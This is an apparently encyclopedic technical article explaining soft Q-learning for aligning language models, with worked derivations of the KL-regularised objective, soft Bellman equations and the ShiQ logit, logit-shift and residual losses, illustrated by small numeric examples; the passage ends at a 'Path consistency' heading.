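# Soft Q-learning for aligning language models without a separate value network

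## What are states, rewards and soft values when the agent is a language model?

Soft Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Ordinary Q-learning estimates, for each action in each situation, the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as possible. This estimate is the action's Q-value. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each situation. Soft Q-learning reduces the agent's reward whenever its behaviour departs from a fixed reference policy. The best policy under this penalty is random, and a short formula derives its probabilities from the Q-values.

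Researchers have applied the method to large language models, programs that write text by choosing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. At each position, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Soft Q-learning also uses a softmax to turn Q-values into probabilities, so a language model's logits can serve as Q-values. One network can then both choose tokens and predict how well a partial response will turn out, while other methods use a separate network for each. Using one network is attractive partly because it reduces the hardware needed. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShiQ* that even small language models have billions of parameters, and that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning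 already needs two models, the one in training and the reference.

### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each move. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give a recent statement of how text generation fits this mould. The state s_t is the prompt x together with all the tokens generated so far. The action a_t is the next token. The next state is the old state with the new token appended, and the process stops when the model chooses a special end-of-response token or reaches a maximum length. A prompt with one complete response, seen as a sequence of states and chosen tokens, is a trajectory. The policy π is the language model itself, and its probability for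 a whole response y is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y|x) = π(a_1|s_1) · π(a_2|s_2) · … · π(a_T|s_T)

Transitions in this process are deterministic because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. Computing a token's value therefore requires the value of only one successor state, with no averaging over possible next states.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* that in a conversation with several turns, the state after the last token of a reply also includes the user's next message, which the model did not write. Clavier and colleagues remark that their results generally carry over to random transitions. The derivations here concern a single response to a single prompt.

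### Where the reward comes from, and why PPO needs a value network

Rewards for language models come mainly from two sources. One is a reward model, a separate network that imitates human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure for training one. Human labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, typically four to nine. The developers then break each ranking into pairs and train the reward model to score the preferred response in each pair higher. The other source is an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests.

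Both kinds of reward usually apply to a finished response. Labellers compare whole responses, so a reward model that has learned from their comparisons has a clear meaning only for whole responses, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, observe that standard practice applies its score only at the last token. An automatic check has nothing to examine in a half-written solution that has not yet reached an answer. The token-level reward is therefore

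r(s_t, a_t) = R(x, y) if a_t ends the response, and 0 otherwise.

Rewards can come before the end of a response, as with process reward models, which score the end of each step in a chain of reasoning. A single reward at the end is more common, but a response of a thousand tokens then gets only one number, with no information about which of the thousand choices contributed to it.

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, gives every token in a response the same credit. It multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the reward of the whole response, so a high reward makes every token more probable, including mistakes. The errors average out over enough samples, but the gradient estimates vary a great deal between batches. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the final reward, namely the expected reward given the state in which the policy chose the token. The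 difference estimates the token's advantage, which is how much better it was than the policy's average choice in that state. Wang and colleagues show that subtracting this baseline reduces the variance without introducing bias.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the dominant algorithm for training on human feedback, relies on advantages of this kind. It therefore needs an expected reward for every partial response. The reward model cannot provide this, so PPO trains another network, called the value network or critic, to predict it. The value network learns by regression, either on the rewards that complete responses earned or on its own prediction one token later. According to Wang and colleagues, training then keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Han and Hu say that token-level advantages are often hard to estimate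 for language models because doing so requires learning a value function over prefixes.

### The objective and its optimum

The penalty for leaving the reference policy takes the form of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i)/q(i)]

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. With it, the training objective is

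J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the expectation is over prompts and over responses that the model π generates. The reference model π_ref is the frozen model that training starts from, often one already trained on human-written demonstrations. The number β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the penalty applies at every token, whereas the reward arrives only at the end of the response. The penalty at each token is β times the log-ratio, log π(a_t|s_t) − log π_ref(a_t|s_t).

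Without the penalty, a model that maximised expected reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this as a collapse of the language model into a degenerate distribution. They read the penalised objective as a form of Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The optimum has exactly that shape:

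π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Several methods that learn directly from preference pairs also start from this formula (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*).

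The proof takes a few lines. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give it for an agent that makes a single choice, and it is worth stating generally because the same argument applies to single tokens. Suppose that an agent picks option i with probability p(i), that option i has score u(i), and that the reference policy picks it with probability q(i). Define

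Z = Σ q(i) exp(u(i)/β) and p*(i) = q(i) exp(u(i)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms of the second definition gives u(i) = β log [p*(i)/q(i)] + β log Z. Substituting this for u(i) in the penalised score makes the reference probabilities cancel:

Σ p(i) u(i) − β KL(p ‖ q) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

Only the last term depends on the agent's choice of p. It can never raise the total, and it vanishes exactly when p = p*. Hence p* is the best policy, and

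max over p of [Σ p(i) u(i) − β KL(p ‖ q)] = β log Σ q(i) exp(u(i)/β)

The right-hand side is a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with each exponential weighted by the reference probability of its option. If the options are whole responses and the scores are their rewards, we get the formula for π*.

That formula is exact, but nobody can evaluate it directly for a real model because the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible responses of ten tokens. Soft values split the sum into one small sum per position.

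### Soft values and the soft Bellman equation

The soft value V(s) is the best expected reward minus KL penalty obtainable from state s onwards. The soft Q-value Q(s, a) is the same quantity once the model has chosen a as the next token. It includes the penalties for later tokens and leaves out the one for a itself, a convention that follows Schulman and colleagues. The two quantities determine each other through the soft Bellman equation:

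Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Here s′ is the state s with a appended, and V(s′) = 0 once the response is complete. In the first line, the value of a choice is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The second line applies the earlier log-sum-exp result, with next tokens as the options and soft Q-values as the scores. Textbook reinforcement learning often includes a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Clavier and colleagues can set it to one because responses have a finite length, so the equations here omit it.

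In ordinary Q-learning, the second line would be V(s) = max_a Q(s, a), because an agent without a penalty takes the best action. With the penalty, an agent that always takes action a incurs a penalty of β log [1/π_ref(a|s)]. It does better to spread its probability over several good actions, and the log-sum-exp is the highest value, after the penalty, that any distribution over actions can achieve. As β approaches zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the ordinary maximum, provided that π_ref gives every action some probability.

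The best probability for each token follows from the same result:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory recovers the formula for whole responses. Each intermediate soft value appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave only the final reward and the soft value of the prompt. That prompt value is V(x) = β log Z(x), whether we sum over whole responses or token by token.

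Papers differ in whether they count the term β log π_ref(a|s) as part of the reward, which can confuse readers who move between them. Rafailov and colleagues include it in the reward, and therefore in Q, so their log-sum-exp has no reference weights and their best policy is a plain softmax of Q/β. Yuan and colleagues also include it, and they divide everything by β. All of these conventions lead to the same policy, but the choice matters when a model's logits are used as Q.

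The soft value also differs from what PPO's value network learns. Yuan and colleagues note that this network, too, estimates reward minus KL penalty. But it does so for the current policy, whereas the soft value is defined for the optimal policy.

### Origins

The recursion predates language models of this kind. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to infer drivers' preferences from their routes. They modelled the road network as a deterministic decision process and gave each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. In one of their examples, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A softmax over ordinary Q-values gives the separate route a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each, because at the first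 junction it compares only the best continuation in each direction. The maximum-entropy model, which has no reference policy, gives each route 1/3, because the soft value of the shared stretch comes from a sum of exponentials that includes both of its good continuations.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey extended the approach to environments with random transitions and wrote the recursion in terms of a soft Q and a soft V. They call the log-sum-exp a "softmax", which is not what the word means in work on language models. They also observed that replacing the log-sum-exp with an ordinary maximum turns their procedure into value iteration, the classical algorithm for finding an optimal policy. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) uses a penalty for leaving a given prior policy, the form needed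 for language models, and calls the method G-learning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) gave soft Q-learning its name, turned the recursion into an algorithm for neural networks and tested it on simulated swimming and walking robots. The robots chose from a continuous range of actions, so the sum over actions became an integral that could not be computed exactly, and an additional network had to be trained to draw actions from the policy. A language model avoids this problem because its vocabulary is finite and it already computes a logit for every token, so the sum at each position is exact and takes little extra compute.

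Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded randomness directly with an entropy bonus, without a reference policy. Schulman and colleagues used the KL penalty and noted that, with a uniform reference policy, it is equivalent to the entropy bonus up to a constant. They also proved that, when the agent's own policy generates the data, the gradient of the soft Q-learning loss equals a policy gradient plus the gradient of an error in the value estimate. Value-based and policy-based training are therefore more similar under a KL penalty than they are usually described to be.

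### Cross-entropy

Language models acquire most of their abilities before any reinforcement learning, by minimising a cross-entropy. For two distributions p and q,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(i) log q(i) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i) is the entropy of p. In pretraining and in fine-tuning on demonstrations, p is the distribution of the training text and q is the model. The loss is then the average of −log π over the tokens that actually occur in the text. Since H(p) does not depend on the model, lowering the cross-entropy means lowering KL(p ‖ q), the divergence from the data to the model.

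Maximising J also minimises a KL divergence, because the identity in the proof above gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for a single prompt. This moves the model towards the target π*. The two distributions are in the opposite order from cross-entropy training, so J averages over responses the model generates itself rather than text supplied by someone else.

### A worked example with two tokens

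We can compute all of these quantities by hand in a very small case. The vocabulary is {a, b}, and every response has exactly two tokens. The reference model is uniform, so each token has probability 1/2 and each response has probability 1/4. We set β = 1, and the reward arrives after the second token.

| Response | Reward R | exp(R) | π_ref | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | ln 6 ≈ 1.792 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
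| ab | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| ba | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The last column comes from the formula for whole responses. Here Z = (6 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 3, so the optimal probability of aa is (1/4) · 6/3 = 1/2. The other probabilities are calculated the same way.

The soft Bellman equation reaches the same probabilities by working backwards from the end. Write V(a) and V(b) for the soft values after a first token of a or b. The second token ends the response, so its soft Q-value is simply the reward:

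V(a) = ln (½ · 6 + ½ · 3) = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.504

V(b) = ln (½ · 2 + ½ · 1) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

The first token earns no reward of its own, so its soft Q-value is the soft value of the state to which it leads:

V(start) = ln (½ · 4.5 + ½ · 1.5) = ln 3 ≈ 1.099

This equals ln Z, as it should. The token probabilities are then

π*(a|start) = ½ · 4.5/3 = 3/4 and π*(b|start) = ½ · 1.5/3 = 1/4

π*(a|a) = ½ · 6/4.5 = 2/3 and π*(b|a) = ½ · 3/4.5 = 1/3

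π*(a|b) = ½ · 2/1.5 = 2/3 and π*(b|b) = ½ · 1/1.5 = 1/3

Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2 for aa, 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/4 for ab, 1/4 · 2/3 = 1/6 for ba and 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12 for bb, which match the table.

The optimal policy has an average reward of about 1.286 and a penalty of about 0.187. The difference, 1.099, is the soft value of the start state. The penalty equals the cross-entropy H(π*, π_ref) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386 minus the entropy of π*, about 1.199. A policy that always wrote aa would get the highest possible reward, 1.792, but subtracting its penalty of ln 4 would leave only 0.405. The untrained reference model has no penalty and scores 0.896, so at this β it does better than the policy that always writes aa.

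The second token is *a* with probability 2/3 whichever token comes first, because the rewards in the table are sums of separate token rewards. An *a* in first place adds ln 3, and an *a* in second place adds ln 2. A learner that receives only the total at the end of each response has to infer how much each token added.

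## How does the soft Bellman equation become a loss on the model's logits?

The soft Bellman equation holds exactly for the soft Q-values of the optimal policy. A network that has not yet learned those values violates the equation at most tokens, and the Bellman residual is the size of the violation. Squaring the residual and averaging it over training data gives a loss. If the data cover every possible response, a network with zero loss represents the optimal policy.

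Clavier and colleagues, who presented ShiQ at NeurIPS 2025, say that applying a standard Q-learning update directly to a language model's logits is ineffective. They derive three losses in turn, each fixing a practical defect in the one before. All three are one-step losses, which relate each token only to the state that follows it. ShiQ's final loss extends the third over longer stretches of a response.

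The derivations rest on one identity. Write ℓ(s, a) for a model's logit for token a in state s, and v_ℓ(s) = log Σ_a exp ℓ(s, a) for the log-partition. Then

log π_ℓ(a|s) = ℓ(s, a) − v_ℓ(s)

As before, s′ is the state s with a appended. When a ends the response, every term that involves s′ is zero.

### The Q-output loss

The most direct approach trains the network to output soft Q-values. If q(s, a) is the output for token a, the loss is

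L_Q(q) = E_D Σ_t [r(s, a) + β log Σ_a′ π_ref(a′|s′) exp(q(s′, a′)/β) − q(s, a)]²

Here E_D is an average over the prompts and responses in a dataset D, and the sum runs over the tokens of each response.

Theorem 1 in ShiQ justifies this loss. It states that exactly one function q satisfies the soft Bellman equation on all admissible transitions, which are those that can occur when the reference model answers a sampled prompt, and that the policy computed from this q maximises the objective J. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. At a final token, the equation reduces to q(s, a) = r(s, a), which determines q there. Once q is known for all states with t + 1 tokens, the equation determines it for states with t tokens. The optimal policy then follows from the same log-sum-exp argument that gave π* from the soft Q-values. The proof requires only that every response ends, so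 it works without a discount factor.

The trouble with L_Q appears when someone uses the trained model. The optimal policy is

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s, a)/β)

so generating text requires both the trained network and the reference model at every token, as well as the value of β used in training. Common decoding methods also need changes. One is temperature sampling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. Another is nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens.

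The formula would also make the initial policy more sharply peaked than the reference model. Training starts from the reference model, so the first outputs are its logits. Inserting them for q gives a policy proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 11, so a token twice as likely as another under the reference model would become 2,048 times as likely.

### The logit loss

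A change of variable removes the need for the reference model during generation. Define

g(s, a) = q(s, a)/β + log π_ref(a|s)

Exponentiating g gives π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s, a)/β), which is exactly the expression for the optimal policy before rescaling. A plain softmax over g is therefore the optimal policy. The log-partition of g is also the soft value divided by β:

v_g(s) = log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s, a)/β) = V(s)/β

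Substituting both facts into the soft Bellman equation gives

β g(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + β v_g(s′)

This is Theorem 2. Because the change of variable is reversible, the solution is again unique. The corresponding loss is

L_logit(g) = E_D Σ_t [r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + β v_g(s′) − β g(s, a)]²

Training still uses the reference model to compute log π_ref for the tokens in the data. After training, the developers can discard the reference model and sample from the new model as they would from any other language model. Yuan and colleagues give the same loss, divided by β², as the language-model form of Bellman residual minimisation, which they trace to Schweitzer and Seidmann (1985).

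### One free number in every state

Adding the same constant to all the logits in a state does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the softmax divides out. A vocabulary of K tokens has K logits but only K − 1 independent probabilities, since the probabilities must sum to one. The common level of the logits, one number per state, therefore has no effect on the policy.

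The logit loss requires v_g(s) to equal V(s)/β at the optimum, so the common level of the logits encodes the soft value, while the differences between them encode the policy. One network can therefore serve as both policy and value function without an extra output.

A pretrained model's logits do not have the right level for this purpose. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so two models with the same cross-entropy can have very different log-partitions. Clavier and colleagues expose the problem by setting all rewards to zero. The reference model is then already the optimal policy, and a policy-gradient method that starts there has an expected gradient of zero. For the logit loss, inserting the reference logits and using log π_ref(a|s) = ℓ_ref(s, a) − v_ref(s) leaves

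L_logit(ℓ_ref) = β² E_D Σ_t [v_ref(s′) − v_ref(s)]²

This is generally positive, so training starts to change a model that is already optimal.

If the two-token example keeps β = 1 and the uniform reference model, but all rewards and logits are 0, the log-partition is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at both positions. The residual is ln 2 − ln 2 = 0 at the first token and 0 − ln 2 = −ln 2 at the second, which ends the response. The loss is therefore (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48 for every trajectory.

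Adding 5 to every logit leaves all probabilities at 1/2 but raises the log-partition to 5.693. The residual at the first token is still zero, but the loss at the second becomes (5 + ln 2)² ≈ 32.4. In a real model, the log-partition varies between positions, so tokens in the middle of a response also add to the loss.

The spurious loss can damage the policy. Suppose each logit is a separate parameter and we take one gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.1, on the single trajectory aa. If the logits start at 0, the step lowers the logit of the second a by 0.139, and that token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.465. If they start at 5, the logit falls by 1.139 and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.243. If the batch also contained ab, both logits would fall equally and the policy would not change. But a batch of real text usually contains only one of the roughly 100,000 possible next tokens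 for a given partial response.

### The shifted loss

The cure is to measure the logits and log-partitions from those of the reference model. Define a new set of logits by adding the reference model's log-partition to g:

ℓ(s, a) = g(s, a) + v_ref(s)

The added term is the same for every token in a state, so ℓ and g give the same policy. It raises the log-partition by the same amount, so v_g(s) = v_ℓ(s) − v_ref(s). Substituting these into the equation of Theorem 2 and writing log π_ref as ℓ_ref − v_ref makes the two copies of v_ref(s) cancel. What remains is Theorem 3:

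β [ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a)] = r(s, a) + β [v_ℓ(s′) − v_ref(s′)]

The loss is the mean square of the difference between the two sides:

L_shift(ℓ) = E_D Σ_t [r(s, a) + β (v_ℓ(s′) − v_ref(s′)) − β (ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a))]²

When the rewards are zero and ℓ = ℓ_ref, every bracket is zero. The gradient of a square is proportional to the quantity being squared, so the gradient is also zero, whatever the level of the pretrained logits.

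Clavier and colleagues obtain the same equation by potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds βφ(s′) − βφ(s) to the reward for each token, where φ is any function of the state. Over a complete response, the intermediate terms cancel and only −βφ(x) remains, where x is the prompt. The total reward of every response to a given prompt therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Choosing φ = −v_ref gives the shifted loss. Wiewiora later showed that, in certain settings, such shaping is equivalent to starting Q-learning from different initial values, which is what training from a pretrained model requires.

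The shifted equation also gives the change in the logits a simple interpretation. Its right-hand side is the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next state, which is the definition of the soft Q-value. At the optimum, therefore,

ℓ(s, a) = ℓ_ref(s, a) + Q(s, a)/β

The trained model adds Q/β to each reference logit. In the two-token example with the original rewards and reference logits of 5, the optimal outputs for the first token are as follows.

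| Loss | Output for a | Output for b | How to compute the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-output | 1.504 | 0.405 | multiply exp(q/β) by π_ref and rescale |
| Logit | 0.811 | −0.288 | softmax |
| Shifted | 6.504 | 5.405 | softmax |

All three rows give the policy from the worked example, 3/4 for a and 1/4 for b. Training starts with both outputs at 5. Under the logit loss, they must fall by 4.2 and 5.3, mostly to correct an offset common to both. Under the shifted loss, they rise by 1.5 and 0.4, which are the soft Q-values.

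The shift adds little computation, since the reference model's forward pass already produces ℓ_ref and v_ref along with its probabilities. When Clavier and colleagues left it out of their final loss, the model performed worse. Yu and colleagues had noticed the same poor starting point in *B-Coder* (2024), a Q-learning method for models that write programs. They addressed it by adding and pretraining a separate value network, which takes more memory.

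### What the data must cover

The three theorems describe functions that satisfy an equation on every admissible transition, but a loss only tests the transitions in its dataset. Clavier and colleagues therefore add a support condition:

supp(D) = supp(ρ π_ref)

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, and the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives a positive probability. The condition means the dataset distribution can produce exactly the same prompts and responses as the reference model. The proportions may differ, so the responses may come from people, older models or the model in training. Under this condition, a loss of zero implies that the Bellman equation holds on every admissible transition, and the minimiser is unique. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly shows that, for a related family of losses, zero loss and full coverage together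 give the optimal token probabilities after every partial response that can occur.

Removing one response from the two-token example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the data contain aa, ab and ba but never bb, and that all reference logits are 0. No term of the shifted loss then fixes the logit of b after a first b. Call it z. It enters only through the log-partition of that state, and the logit of the first b can adjust to any value of z:

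ℓ(start, b) = ln [(2 + e^z)/2]

The correct value is z = 0, but z = ln 7 also gives a loss of zero. At z = ln 7, the model chooses b first with probability 1/2 and then b again with probability 7/9, so it writes bb, the response with the lowest reward, about 39% of the time. The optimal policy writes bb about 8% of the time.

No real dataset meets the condition, because a softmax gives every token some probability, so the reference model's support includes every possible string up to the maximum length. In practice the method relies on the network's starting point and its ability to generalise from the responses it was trained on. In the example, nothing in particular pushes z up to ln 7 if the model starts from the reference logits and is never trained on bb.

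Yuan and colleagues give a finite-data version of the condition for a loss that squares one residual per response. They bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable J. The bound shrinks as the number of responses grows, and it increases with the square root of a coefficient that measures how much the distribution of tokens and states in the data differs from the distributions under policies the model can represent. Partial coverage thus weakens the guarantee gradually, though the bound assumes that the network can represent the optimal Q-values exactly.

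### Minimising the residual or using a target network

The value of the next state in these losses comes from the network in training, so changing the parameters moves both sides of the equation. If δ is the residual at one token of the shifted loss, the gradient of its square is

∇δ² = 2βδ [∇v_ℓ(s′) − ∇ℓ(s, a)]

When δ is positive, a gradient step raises the logit of the chosen token and lowers the log-partition of the next state. ShiQ uses this approach, called residual minimisation.

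Most deep Q-learning removes the first term in the bracket. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which brought neural networks into Q-learning, does this. DQN computes the value of the next state with a second copy of the network, called the target network. The copy stays fixed while the main network learns to match its predictions, and is regularly updated to the main network's current parameters. Learning from one's own estimate of a later value is called bootstrapping. Each round is an ordinary regression onto fixed numbers, and later values influence earlier ones but not the reverse.

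The first argument against using a target network with language models is memory, because it would be a third model of the same size. Guo and colleagues used one for the value terms in an earlier application of soft Q-learning to text in 2022, but Clavier and colleagues consider it unnecessary.

The second argument concerns convergence. Repeatedly applying the Bellman equation reduces the error when the algorithm stores a separate value for each state and action, but it may not when a parametric model approximates all the values at once. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) analyses the alternative of minimising the squared soft residual by gradient descent. This loss is differentiable, because the log-sum-exp has no kinks, unlike an ordinary maximum, but it is not convex. With a separate parameter for every state and action, its only stationary point is the solution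 of the soft Bellman equation, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. With a linear model, gradient descent still reaches a stationary point, though there may be several. The proofs cover discounted tasks that never end and losses that include every state, so they support residual minimisation for language models only by analogy.

Yuan and colleagues construct an example in which freezing the values makes training get stuck. There are two actions with rewards 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the model can represent only two sets of logits, (0, 0) and the optimal (10, 0). With the current value frozen at its level for (0, 0), and rewards divided by β, keeping those logits gives a loss of 100. Switching to (10, 0) gives about 173, because the frozen value no longer matches the new logits. The algorithm therefore never switches, whereas minimising the loss directly selects (10, 0), where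 the loss is zero. This is limited evidence against target networks, because the example freezes the value of the current state, while DQN freezes only that of the next. The result also depends on allowing only two sets of logits. Logits of (1, 0) would give a loss of about 93, so a model that could represent them would start to move away from (0, 0).

*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) compared minimising the residual with directly maximising the expected reward and concluded that the residual is generally a bad proxy. Geist and Pietquin later co-authored ShiQ. Lee and Yang summarise the finding more narrowly, saying that the residual can be a poor proxy unless the training data visit states about as often as the optimal policy does. Fine-tuning may come closer to meeting this condition than most reinforcement learning, since the optimal policy stays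 near the reference model when β is large and the reference model can generate the data. When β is small, the optimal policy can differ greatly from the reference model. Lee and Yang also cite Fujimoto and colleagues (2022), who showed that a lower Bellman error need not mean more accurate values, because errors can cancel and because incomplete data allow several solutions, as happens when the response bb is missing.

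Small residuals can add up over a long response. If no residual exceeds ε, the error in a soft Q-value can be as large as ε times the number of tokens that remain, since each step can add another ε. In a response of 1,000 tokens, residuals of 0.01 could produce an error of 10, which is large when the reward is 0 or 1. This is a worst case, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel, but a low average loss per token does not guarantee accurate values at the start of the response.

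Some methods avoid both a frozen copy and the raw residual. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) collects fresh responses from the current model, estimates the value of each token, then trains the Q-values to match these estimates. The estimates are λ-returns, which are weighted averages of predictions over different numbers of future steps. Unlike ShiQ, this method does not learn off-policy.

### Random replies and the double-sampling problem

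Residual minimisation has a well-known flaw in environments with random transitions. The soft Bellman equation then contains the average value of the next state, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], but a dataset usually records only one next state for each action. Squaring the residual for that one sample gives, on average,

E[(Q − r − V(s′))²] = (Q − r − E[V(s′)])² + Var[V(s′)]

The first term is the loss we want. The second is the variance of the next state's value, which depends on the network. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total by making the values of good and bad next states more alike than they really are. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) explains that an unbiased gradient requires two independent samples of the next state from the same starting point, a requirement known as the double-sampling problem.

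This bias comes from randomness in the next state after the model has chosen a token. Within a single response from a language model, transitions are deterministic, so two samples of the next state would be identical and the variance is zero. Lee and Yang credit Saleh and Jiang (2019) with this observation for deterministic environments in general. The number of possible tokens does not cause the bias, although *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* associates it with very large token sets and recommends a loss over whole trajectories to avoid it. When a model answers an arithmetic question in one response, a token-level loss is also unbiased.

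Random replies from users or tools bring the problem back. Suppose a model sends a request to an online service, which succeeds half the time. After a success the model can only finish with a reward of 2, and after a failure only with a reward of 0. The correct values of the two outcomes are 2 and 0, and the correct Q-value of sending the request is 1. With these values, the squared residuals add up to 1 per trajectory. Changing the outcome values to 1.5 and 0.5 lowers the total to 0.5, the minimum, so training converges to these values and understates the difference between success and failure.

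The same happens with a real user, whose next message the model cannot predict. The bias enters only where a reply arrives, and a tool that always returns the same result for the same call adds none. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that random transitions would bias their residual loss. A developer can remove the bias by sampling two replies from the same point in a conversation, but only with a simulated user. A target network also removes it, because the frozen copy supplies the next state's value and the variance no longer depends on the parameters being trained. The extra memory may therefore be worthwhile in long conversations with unpredictable partners.

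### Q-learning with 100,000 possible tokens

Q-learning needs a value for every possible action, and for years researchers considered this impractical for text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2015) studied text-based games in which each action is a phrase or sentence. It rejected networks with one output per action because the number of actions is large and often unknown in advance. *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch* (2021) called value-based algorithms less scalable to large vocabularies. *QLASS* (2025) repeated the objection for language agents, contrasting the unbounded set of possible texts with the 18 actions of an Atari game. It added that random exploration rarely produces text that earns a reward.

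Much of this objection no longer applies when each action is a single token. The possible actions are then the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3, which has 128,000. The model already computes a logit for each of them at every position, or 128 million logits for a 1,000-token response. The shifted loss uses the logit of each chosen token and the log-partition at each position, both of which ordinary cross-entropy training already computes. Treating the logits as Q-values therefore adds no outputs to the network and hardly any arithmetic.

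Fine-tuning starts with a model that already writes coherent text, and it can use responses from that model or from an existing dataset. The worry about exploration applies to an agent that begins by acting at random.

A large vocabulary can still slow learning statistically, because the loss at each position contains the Bellman residual of only one chosen token. The other 127,999 logits enter only through log-partitions, so the model learns about untried tokens mostly by generalising. *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found some evidence of this effect in translation models trained first on example translations and then with reinforcement learning. Models with a target vocabulary of 1,000 tokens ended about one point higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, than models with 17,000 to 31,000 tokens. The difference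 is modest and the models were much weaker than current ones, but it suggests that vocabulary size affects how much reinforcement learning can achieve even when computing the values takes little time.

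## How does a reward given at the end reach the earlier tokens?

The shifted loss trains each token's logit using the value of the next state. When the only reward comes at the end of a response, only the last token's residual contains that reward. An earlier token gets no useful signal until training has changed the value of the state after it, so the reward moves back through the response about one token per update.

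In the two-token example, the reward for the response *aa* reaches the first token only at the second gradient step. Suppose β = 1, all reference logits are 0, each logit is a separate parameter, and the learning rate is 0.1. At the start, the residual is 1.792 at the second token and zero at the first. The first step therefore raises the logit of the second *a* by 0.358 and doesn't change the logit of the first. The estimated value of the state between the two tokens is now 0.195, so the second step also raises the logit of the first *a*, but only by 0.039.

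Clavier and colleagues point out that a response of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 such updates before the reward affects its first token. They expect neural networks to behave similarly, although a network shares parameters across positions, so an update at one position also changes logits at others. The signal also weakens as it moves back through the response. A small rise in a token's logit raises the log-partition by that rise times the token's probability, so if the probability is 0.1, only a tenth of the change is passed back.

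The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is an n-step return, which adds up the actual rewards of the next n steps and then adds an estimate of the value of what follows. But if another policy generated the data, those rewards reflect that policy's later choices, which may have been poor. Off-policy versions correct for this with importance weights, the ratios of the probabilities under the two policies, which multiply over a response. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the new model than under the old one, the weight is about 21,000. Weights that vary this widely make the gradient estimates very noisy. Computing them also requires the probabilities under the policy that produced the data, which nobody has for text written by people.

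### Path consistency

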